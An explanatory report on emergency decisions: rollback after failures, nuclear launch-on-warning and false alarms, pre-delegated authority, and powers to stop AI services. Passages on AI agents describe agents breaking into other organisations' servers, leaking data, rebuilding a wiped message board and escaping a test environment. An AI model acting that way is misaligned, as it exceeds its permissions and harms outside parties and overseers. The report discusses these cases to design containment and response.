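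Knight also had no procedure for handling such an incident. Its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flagged orders then triggered the old function on those servers too.

Rolling back looked like the right first move under Google's rule, because the trouble had begun with a new release. It failed because the earlier version had never worked with the orders it was now receiving. A rollback restores the old software but not the conditions in which it worked. Disconnecting the program from the exchanges would have been safer, because it would have stopped the orders whichever version was at fault. Knight would still have held billions of dollars of unwanted shares, but the position would have stopped growing.

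Stopping Knight's program could not undo its trades. In 37 stocks, prices moved more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume, and other investors bought and sold at those prices. Returning to the old version of a program likewise does not reverse events such as data leaks. Google's calculations of how much harm a canary prevents leave out such events and cover failed requests.

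### What rollback can undo after an AI agent has acted

A company can roll back much of an AI agent if it keeps the previous model, instructions and permissions, along with a copy of the agent's workspace. If a new version caused the bad behaviour, returning to the old one should stop it.

Restoring only the workspace may not help if the behaviour comes from the model. OpenAI's staff wiped the message board its agents were using, but new agents soon built another.

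Rollback also does not undo what the agent has done on other organisations' systems. Someone has to find each action and decide whether it can be reversed, and often that decision belongs to the other organisation. An account the agent created is easy to delete once somebody knows about it. Reversing a payment or trade requires either the other party's agreement or an authority with the power to cancel it, as when exchanges cancelled trades after the 2010 flash crash. If the agent has copied a password, the owner can make the copy useless by changing the password. Copied personal data, such as medical histories, has no such remedy because the people it describes cannot change it.

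Staged release protects less against failures by such agents than against failures in ordinary software. Giving a new version 1 percent of the work limits the number of failures, but a single agent in that 1 percent can leak a database. The error rate may also stay normal, since an agent that breaks into another company's server to finish its task could count as a success. Google warns of a related danger in testing, where artificial requests to a billing system could charge real customers' cards.

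The company can clean up faster if it has logged every request the agent made to outside systems. It can then tell each affected organisation what the agent did and which credentials to replace. Otherwise, it has to wait for those organisations to discover the damage.

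## Deciding within minutes on a warning of nuclear attack

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. Even so, since the late 1970s the United States has kept the option of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. The president alone would decide, within a few minutes. No president is known to have faced that choice, but US and Soviet warning systems have raised false alarms, and declassified records and official reviews describe how officers dealt with several of them.

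### Where the half-hour goes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Bruce Blair (2019) worked out how the US government would spend that time. He had been a launch officer for US land-based Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s.

| Minutes after a Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
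| 4 | Warning teams must report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and phone his advisers |
| 9–10 | The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president on the threat and his options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his identity with a code |
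| 18–22 | The Pentagon sends the order and launch crews check that it is genuine |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

Detection and notification take nine minutes, briefing and decision take eight and a half, and execution takes nine and a half. After a one-minute briefing, the president has at most seven minutes to think. The defence secretary and other senior advisers take part only if staff reach them in time, and according to Blair, they speak only if the president asks for their views.

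Other estimates are similar or shorter. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who put the president's time at less than ten minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, puts it at two or three minutes at best. NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, notes that land-based missiles need about two minutes to launch and submarines twelve, leaving 18 to 28 minutes for everything before that.

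A US radar network of the 1960s could give only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from a submarine near the coast. In 1981 a Pentagon study considered a submarine attack on command posts and communications, with 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and the first strikes. It found no combination of equipment and procedure fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. Launch on warning of such an attack was probably impossible if a human had to make the decision.

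### Why launch on warning exists

Missile silos cannot move, and an enemy knows where they are. By the late 1960s US planners feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy or disable many of them in a surprise attack. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Air Force planners in 1968 worried that Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the silos to stop Minuteman missiles from taking off. They thought firing on warning was the best military answer but politically unacceptable. New satellites in the early 1970s then raised the warning time for land-based missiles from about 15 minutes to between 25 and 30, which made firing on warning practical.

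Many supporters of launch on warning cared more about the threat than about carrying it out. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that a Soviet planner would see little point in attacking silos that might be empty when the warheads arrived. For this to work, the United States only had to look able to launch in time. Under a directive that President Reagan later signed, the country was not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning but was to leave Soviet planners unsure of what it would do.

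The strongest objections came from inside the government. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but said that as a matter of policy he should not have to. In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, wrote in a memo that the warning systems were not good enough to show whether the missile fields were under attack, and that US missiles launched in this way would mostly hit empty Soviet silos. His superiors did not act on it. The option had entered the war plan on 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before warning screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack.

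### Forces that can wait

In 1970, Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator, listed three ways to deal with the vulnerability of missile silos. The United States could build the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move the whole force to sea.

Moving the weapons to submarines removes the deadline. If an enemy cannot find the submarines, a president loses few weapons by waiting until the warheads land, learning who fired them and how many there were, and answering hours or days later. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start to launch 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian missiles, when the first of those would already have landed. The Japan Times (2017) reported on nuclear strategists who want to scrap the land-based missiles. Supporters of these missiles reply that an enemy would have to aim hundreds of warheads at the silos. That benefit does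 not depend on launching on warning, since the warheads would hit the silos whether or not the missiles had left.

Even if a country's nuclear weapons survive an attack, someone must also survive to order their use. An attack that killed the president and cut communications could leave submarines without orders, which is one reason governments have granted some nuclear authority to commanders in advance.

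Bombers offer a partial solution because their crews can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. Launching them therefore requires much less certainty than taking an irreversible step. According to a White House planning study around 1960, the United States would probably never launch missiles on the basis of a warning system alone, because nobody could call them back. In his directive, Reagan told the Air Force to be ready to launch bombers on warning.

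### Training data and a failed chip

The US warning system dealt with ambiguous signals every day. Satellites detect launches by the heat of the rocket engine, and other events on the ground and in the atmosphere look similar. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that officers held 78 conference calls in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, on top of 1,544 routine ones. If a threat still seemed possible, they called a second conference with more senior officers, as they did four times between October 1979 and June 1980. A third kind of conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

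On 9 November 1979, technicians were using the computers of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that runs missile warning, to test software that simulated a Soviet attack. Through an error they could never reproduce, the simulated missiles appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

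Accounts differ on how long the officers were fooled. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, says that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles. According to the headline of a later document release by the National Security Archive, eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. They also told him that they had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

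The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had seen nothing, and soon ordered bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

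Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The satellites and radars, some of which sent their data to the command posts directly as well as through NORAD, had detected nothing. The numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and they differed between command posts.

NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending. On 6 June, engineers looking for the fault ran the same equipment and reproduced the alarm, and some bomber crews started their engines again.

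In a well-known story that probably belongs to the first of these June nights, Odom, the officer who had distrusted the sensors, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had seen no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which quotes the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better, and a chip turning zeros into twos could have produced the figure of 2,200.

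*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, lists simple repairs: a separate test centre that cost $16 million, a different format for the line checks, and a display that shows NORAD what it is sending. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but its new instructions told him that in most conditions he should first compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data.

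### A satellite over Montana and a rocket from Norway

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from computer failures, but the one on 26 September 1983 came from a sensor. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to assess the warning for his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so this was weak evidence at first. Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Soviet investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had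 registered on the satellite as rocket exhaust.

The alarm came at a bad time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. A report by US intelligence advisers, described in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), later concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger that year.

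Nobody outside Russia knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as real, so it is unclear whether he prevented a war. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented, and specialists disagree about whether Moscow ever planned to launch before warheads had landed. If it did not, his superiors would have had more evidence before they acted.

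On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a large rocket climbing fast off northern Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its path and the way its stages separated resembled those of a US submarine-launched missile. Such a missile could have been the first shot of an attack, meant to blind Russia's radars. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within about ten minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. Norway had notified the Russian government of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Some specialists think accounts exaggerate the danger, since a single rocket gave Yeltsin little reason to order a launch.

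### Hawaii's 38 minutes

Hawaii's false alert of 13 January 2018 was a warning to the public and involved no decision to launch, but it shows how hard it can be to retract a warning. At 8:07 a.m. the state's emergency agency sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across Hawaii saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), written for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and presented to a Senate committee, describes how the mistake happened. A supervisor started a drill at a shift change, using a recording that contained the words of a live alert as well as the word "exercise" three times. One officer mistook it for a real warning, and the agency's procedures let him send the alert alone.

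Broadcasters and phone companies passed the alert on within seconds, as the system requires. The agency's own officials received it on their phones at 8:10 and started to cancel it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). US Pacific Command, which would tell the state about a real missile, quickly confirmed that there was none, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Yet the agency did not tell the public the alert was false until 8:20, on social media. It took 38 minutes to send a correction through the system that had carried the alert, while a missile from North Korea would have landed in about 20 minutes.

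Officials knew within three minutes that the alert was false. Nearly all the delay in correcting it came after that, because the checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. The main remedies were a second person to approve such messages and a prepared correction for the same channels. A second approval would slow a real warning slightly, but it would have stopped this false alert, because only one officer that morning believed the attack was real.

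### What an alarm is worth

A good sensor can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that sensors detect 99 percent of attacks, and that a convincing false alarm comes once in 1,000 days. Then

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system would raise roughly 100 false alarms and detect one attack. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore about 1 percent.

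Better detection would hardly change the probability that a warning is real. If the sensors caught 99.9 percent of attacks, it would still be about 1 percent, whereas cutting false alarms to one every 10,000 days would raise it to 9 percent. The assumed false-alarm rate may be too low. In 1969 a White House analyst expected the new warning satellites to produce one false alarm a year, which would lower the probability to about 0.4 percent.

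The probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on the daily chance of attack, which is a guess. If a crisis raised that chance to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same equipment would have about a 50 percent probability of being real. The calculation is therefore least reassuring in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to act on an alarm.

A second sensor helps much more. Consider a radar that also detects 99 percent of attacks and would wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000. If it sees missiles too, the probability of an attack rises from the peacetime 1 percent to about 91 percent. If it sees nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. This is why the US system checks a satellite's report of heat against a radar's report of a solid object. In Blair's timeline the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is already deliberating. If he has to decide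 before then, the probability of an attack is still only 1 percent on the evidence he has.

The calculation holds only if the two sensors fail independently. An error in the computers that combine their data could make both appear to detect the same missiles.

Even a 1 percent chance of nuclear attack justifies some action. SAC's order to start the bombers' engines on 3 June did little harm and was easy to undo. Launching missiles at those odds would start a nuclear war by mistake 99 times out of 100.

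### Skill or luck

Hart and Goldwater took the June alarms as evidence that the system worked. They concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the machines' bad data and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown, by then defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alarms but said that human safeguards would keep them from leading to anything irretrievable. Peter Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, uses the senators' report against critics who call the land-based missiles dangerous. Huessy is a defence consultant who supports those missiles, but the details support his argument in the case of June 1980, when officers had three separate reasons to disbelieve their screens and the president's conference never met.

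Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if relations with the Soviet Union had been worse. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers who checked the sensors would have found real launches. In testimony in 1985, GAO said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

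Screens or sensors seemed to show an attack during five false alarms, one in November 1979, two in June 1980, one in September 1983 and one in January 1995. None led to a launch, but five safe outcomes are too few to show that the risk was low. If each alarm had carried a one in five chance of ending in a launch, all five would still have passed safely about a third of the time. The true risk was probably much lower, because in most cases several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone fired.

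People caught each error by using evidence that the failed component had not produced, such as direct sensor data in 1980 and the rocket's later path in 1995. Petrov had the least evidence and relied on his idea of what an American attack would look like, so he would have mistaken a small first strike for a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater warned that officers busy tracing false data might be slow to recognise a real attack that followed.

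### Human control and AI in warning systems

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024 about 60 countries, not including China, endorsed a document at a summit in Seoul that called for human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. That November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision. A US defence law passed in December 2024 made it policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, though the United States and Russia voted against it. None of these commitments includes a way to check that governments are keeping them.

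The debate over AI now centres on warning, since hardly anyone openly proposes letting software order a launch. Supporters say AI could give leaders more time by combining sensor data faster. If software cut Blair's first nine minutes to five, the president would have up to eleven minutes to think instead of seven, and would be more likely to have the radars' report before deciding. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, argued in 2024 that AI would improve decisions but must never make them.

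Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack to train or test such software on. Developers would have to use simulations and test launches, so they would be least able to check how the software performs in a real attack, the case that matters most. Kahneman and Klein's condition that an algorithm needs a body of similar past cases is not met, so the software would not deserve much confidence. A single program that interpreted both satellite and radar data could also make the same mistake with both, which would remove the independence that makes a second sensor valuable.

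People may also defer to the software. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new and he knew its weaknesses. A president with seven minutes to decide would find it much harder to disagree with a program that had a long record of being right, especially since decades without an attack would have given the program no chance to misjudge one. He would still make the decision himself, as Biden and Xi promised. The Seoul document also covers the information that leads up to the decision, but it sets no limit on how much of the assessment software may do.

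## Giving responders authority in advance

Pre-delegated authority is power given in advance to named responders to act when they cannot reach their leaders in time. President Eisenhower adopted it in the 1950s because a surprise attack could leave US forces without orders. Less drastic versions are common. For example, the Texas grid operators who cut off customers in 2021 did not have to ask anyone first.

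### The parts of a delegation

A usable delegation specifies who may act, what has to happen first, what they may do, how long the permission lasts and who reviews the decision afterwards. For example, an AI company preparing for an agent that breaks out of its test environment might let the on-call security engineer stop the run and cancel the agent's credentials as soon as it contacts an outside server without permission. The stop would last four hours unless a manager renewed it, and a panel would read the logs within a week.

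If advance authority doesn't name a person and a trigger, staff can receive an alert and let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. If it doesn't limit what responders can do, a panicking engineer might delete the logs that would explain the incident. An emergency restriction with no expiry can outlast the emergency, and without a review nobody finds out that the trigger was badly chosen.

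Waiting for approval risks acting too late, and acting without it risks acting wrongly. Let *p* be the chance that the trigger marks a real emergency, *H* the extra harm if responders wait for approval, and *C* the harm they do by acting on a false alarm. Acting at once does less harm on average if

p·H > (1 − p)·C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose shutting down an AI service for an hour costs its customers $1 million, and an hour's delay in stopping it during a real incident costs $9 million. The engineer should then stop the service whenever the chance of a real incident is above 10 percent. If a manager could restore a wrongly stopped service within five minutes, a false alarm would cost only about $83,000, and a 1 percent chance would be enough to justify stopping it. Quick review lets responders act on weaker evidence, but only when someone can undo the action.

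### Stopping flights and shooting them down

On 11 September 2001, US officials had to make both kinds of decision within an hour. The times come from the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report.

By 9:25 on 11 September 2001, two hijacked airliners had hit the World Trade Center and a third was missing. A manager at the national command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs. While executives were discussing it, the command centre gave the order itself. At 9:42 the centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, learned from the news that a plane had struck the Pentagon, and he told every facility to land all aircraft at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given that order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

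Asking for fighters went less well, and the outcome depended on people's willingness to skip steps. Controllers in Boston bypassed the official chain and phoned NORAD's north-east sector directly at 8:37. This gave the military nine minutes' warning before the first crash, the most it received for any of the four hijackings. When the sector's commander asked for permission to launch fighters, General Larry Arnold told him to go ahead and get the authority later.

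The Cleveland controllers tracking United 93 followed the rules. At 9:36 they asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The command centre told them that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, the command centre raised the question with headquarters, where an official replied that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never made the request. NORAD's sector first heard about United 93 from Cleveland at 10:07, after the plane had crashed during the passengers' revolt.

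The order to shoot down hijacked aircraft came later still.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Cheney, told that a hijacked plane is 80 miles away, authorises fighters to engage it |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly relays the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre |
| 10:18–10:20 | President Bush confirms it by phone |
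| 10:31 | General Arnold has it sent to the north-east sector by instant message |

Cheney said that Bush had already approved the idea in an earlier call, though no surviving notes record that call. The Commission estimated that United 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the authorisation reached the sector. Even then, the sector's officers did not pass it to the pilots, because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots had not been told why they were flying, and when the lead pilot saw the Pentagon on fire, he thought of a Russian cruise missile.

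At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and had already brought down a couple of aircraft. He was wrong on both points. A Secret Service agent had also relayed instructions to a general of the District of Columbia's Air National Guard. From 10:42 the general's pilots took off "weapons free", which left the decision to fire to the lead pilot. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about these flights. Two groups of fighters were soon circling the capital under different rules of engagement.

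A faster order could also have killed the wrong people. At about 10:30 officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised fighters to engage what turned out to be a medical helicopter. NORAD had also launched fighters that morning to meet a hijacked plane that had already crashed, and had followed a Delta flight that had not been hijacked.

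The FAA's managers could act well without a detailed rule because a grounded aircraft is safe. If they had been wrong, the result would have been delays. To carry out the shoot-down order, pilots needed to know exactly which aircraft they could attack and on what evidence, and nobody had worked that out beforehand.

### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

Eisenhower first approved nuclear weapons for air defence over US territory in the mid-1950s, then signed a wider authorisation in May 1957. Officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how the president repeatedly tightened the wording himself.

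The authority went to a few top commanders, including the heads of SAC and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Eisenhower did not want it to pass to lower commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allows a commander to use it only when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his successor. The commander also had to make sure he did not assume the power "through accident or misinformation". The authority lapsed as soon as he could communicate with the president again.

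A commander's authority depended on how dangerous the action was. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which McGeorge Bundy wrote for President Johnson, covers four situations. Against incoming bombers, or a submarine about to launch missiles at the United States, commanders could fire without contacting the president, but only at military targets in the air or at sea. In the other cases, according to the National Security Archive, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president that was consistent with preserving his command. If Soviet forces attacked US troops abroad and he could not reach the president, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory.

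According to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, a February 1957 draft limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

The rules were careful but had serious gaps. They did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on US forces overseas, so if Soviet bloc tanks had overrun US forces in West Germany, the American commander could have started a nuclear war. Burr thinks this fitted Eisenhower's view of deterrence, though the president had reservations about it.

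Another gap concerned lost communications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to try every available means of communication to find out whether an attack had occurred. If he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that one had. Much of the text remains secret, and that part may contain other checks. But communications can fail for ordinary reasons. On 24 November 1961, SAC lost contact with both NORAD and the missile-warning radar in Greenland because a single relay station in Colorado had failed, and it put its bomber crews on alert.

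Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, never to go off without a proper order, and to stay under civilian control. Pre-delegating launch authority to commanders serves the first aim at the expense of the other two. Because pre-delegation has to work when Washington can no longer give orders, the weapons can't have locks that open only with a code from Washington. A commander who can act alone can also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground, well before anything the pre-delegation instructions described as an attack.

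Feaver and Geers still see a case for giving authority in advance. The legal line of succession would be too slow, and few of the officials on it would know how to run a nuclear war. If command passed down the military hierarchy instead, several people might act as president at once when communications failed and then returned. They find the argument much stronger for defensive weapons, which are useful for only a short time and do less damage if someone fires them by mistake.

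By 1968, eleven years after Eisenhower signed the authorisation, the plan provided, in some circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these powers in 1976, and whether any remain is not public.

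### What Germany's court would not allow

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into a skyscraper. Germany then passed an Aviation Security Act that let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent it. The law named the defence minister as the decision-maker and specified when and how force could be used. American officials had no rule that specific on 11 September 2001.

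The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the power for two reasons. One concerned the division of powers. The constitution allows the federal government to send soldiers to help the states in a disaster or grave accident, but the court held that this did not extend to using military weapons.

The other basis for the ruling was the right to life together with human dignity. The court held that a state may not shoot down an airliner to save people on the ground, because it would be using innocent passengers as a means. It rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, since a short life has the same protection as a long one. It also doubted that a minister would have reliable facts, because nobody on the ground can be sure what is happening in the cabin, and Germany is so small that he would have to decide before anyone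 could find out. Shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate human dignity.

For the court, then, no probability *p* was high enough when *C* was the deliberate killing of innocent passengers. The legal scholar Lepsius describes the question as whether security may override the life of individuals, and says the court's answer was "definitely not".

Later rulings changed the first ground but not the second. In 2012 the court accepted that the armed forces could use military weapons at home in a catastrophe. In 2013 it struck down a clause that let the defence minister order such a deployment alone in urgent cases, because the constitution gives that decision to the whole cabinet even when it is urgent.

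### Patriot and the missing second look

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries, which defend troops against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three airmen died and that another American pilot bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked him. The batteries also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so allied aircraft made up two of the eleven targets, or 18 percent, a share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

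The crews had authority to fire within seconds because a ballistic missile leaves no time to ask permission. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to SpaceNews, the board thought that the system had too much autonomy, that troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets, and that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly.

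Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than on spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had left operators without some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

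A rule against firing automatically on aircraft would not have protected the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq. Iraq's air force did not fly, so any aircraft near a battery was almost certainly friendly. But the software had not classified either of the two as an aircraft, and it identified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Limits on automatic fire do not help if the system that applies them misidentifies the target. The crews needed information that did not depend on their own radar, but their batteries could not combine its data with data from other sensors.

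The flaw was also old. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board said the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

### Japan's approval rule

Japan is trying to combine fast action against cyberattacks with an independent check. Laws passed in May 2025 allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, to break into servers used for attacks and disable them. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports that these powers took effect on 1 October 2026. Dark Reading explains that the police powers belong to specially appointed "cyber harm prevention officers".

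Normally, officials who learn of an attack first discuss whether to act, at the National Security Council if necessary. An independent commission, headed by Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, then gives or refuses final permission. The police must also consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad.

The law lets officers act without the commission's approval if they have particular grounds to believe there is no time to get it, but they must notify the commission promptly afterwards. The commission can then examine what they did and recommend changes.

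An attack like the five-minute theft from a cloud vault would be over before officials had met. Only the exception could help against it, and only if officers already knew which server to disable. The normal procedure suits servers that attackers use for days or weeks. The risk is that officers start to treat every attack as urgent, so that review afterwards replaces prior approval. How often they use the exception will be a better guide to how the law works than its text, but by October 2026 the exception had been in force for only days.

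Japan's government cannot use its new powers to collect and analyse communications data until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). For more than a year, officers will have the power to disable hostile servers without the main new tool for finding them. They will have to rely on other information, including the breach reports that operators of power plants, railways and other infrastructure must now file. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats, expects the main difficulty to be connecting clues from different victims quickly enough. A faster approval rule would not solve that detection problem.

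Critics worry about privacy and the commission. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* notes that the commission's effectiveness and independence are unclear. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* raises the question of how to stop the government from overusing its powers.

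### Objections and how far the safeguards answer them

One objection is that advance authority lets unelected people make grave decisions. Feaver and Geers answer that the president keeps the legal authority, sets the terms and can take control back once communications return. This answer is weaker when the public does not know about the delegation. In the 1964 election campaign Johnson denied that commanders had any such power, and he did not correct himself after Bundy advised him to make a statement. Historians first wrote about the instructions in the early 1980s. By contrast, Japan's parliament passed its law in public, and Germans could challenge theirs in court.

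A delegate may also misuse the power. Narrow scope limits the damage if he stays within the terms, but it does little to stop someone like LeMay who is prepared to go beyond them. Requiring a second person's approval gives more protection and may take only seconds. Hawaii's false missile alert went out because one officer could send it alone.

The hardest cases are the ones that rule-makers did not foresee. US hijacking procedures in 2001 were not designed for hijackers who would try to make a plane disappear and then use it as a weapon. A longer list of triggers might have covered that, but it would have missed the next surprise. Sliney's broad discretion worked that morning, and the step he took was safe and easy to reverse. It seems sensible to give responders wide authority to stop things and to reserve detailed conditions for destructive actions, such as breaking into somebody else's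 server. Wide authority is less safe where stopping a service causes harm, as when a hospital depends on it.

Automatic expiry stops an emergency power from becoming permanent. Eisenhower's grant of authority ended when the commander could reach the president, and Feaver and Geers doubt that control would pass back smoothly in a fast-moving crisis. A time limit is simpler, because nobody has to judge whether the emergency is over. But if the order expires during the incident, the system that responders stopped will restart, so an official has to be able to renew the order quickly.

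Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards cannot help anyone it has already harmed, but it can improve the rule for next time if someone is required to act on the findings. The Patriot's known weakness went unrepaired because no one was required to act on the findings.

### Whether a government can stop an AI service at once

No major government seems to have a power designed to stop an AI service within minutes. Existing powers come from product safety, data protection and emergency law.

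On paper, the European Union gives its regulators the most authority. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. The Commission usually requests information, evaluates the model or holds talks with the company first. National authorities must evaluate an AI system before they can order a company to correct or withdraw it. If the system poses a risk, they can set a deadline of up to 15 working days and temporarily ban the system if the company fails to comply.

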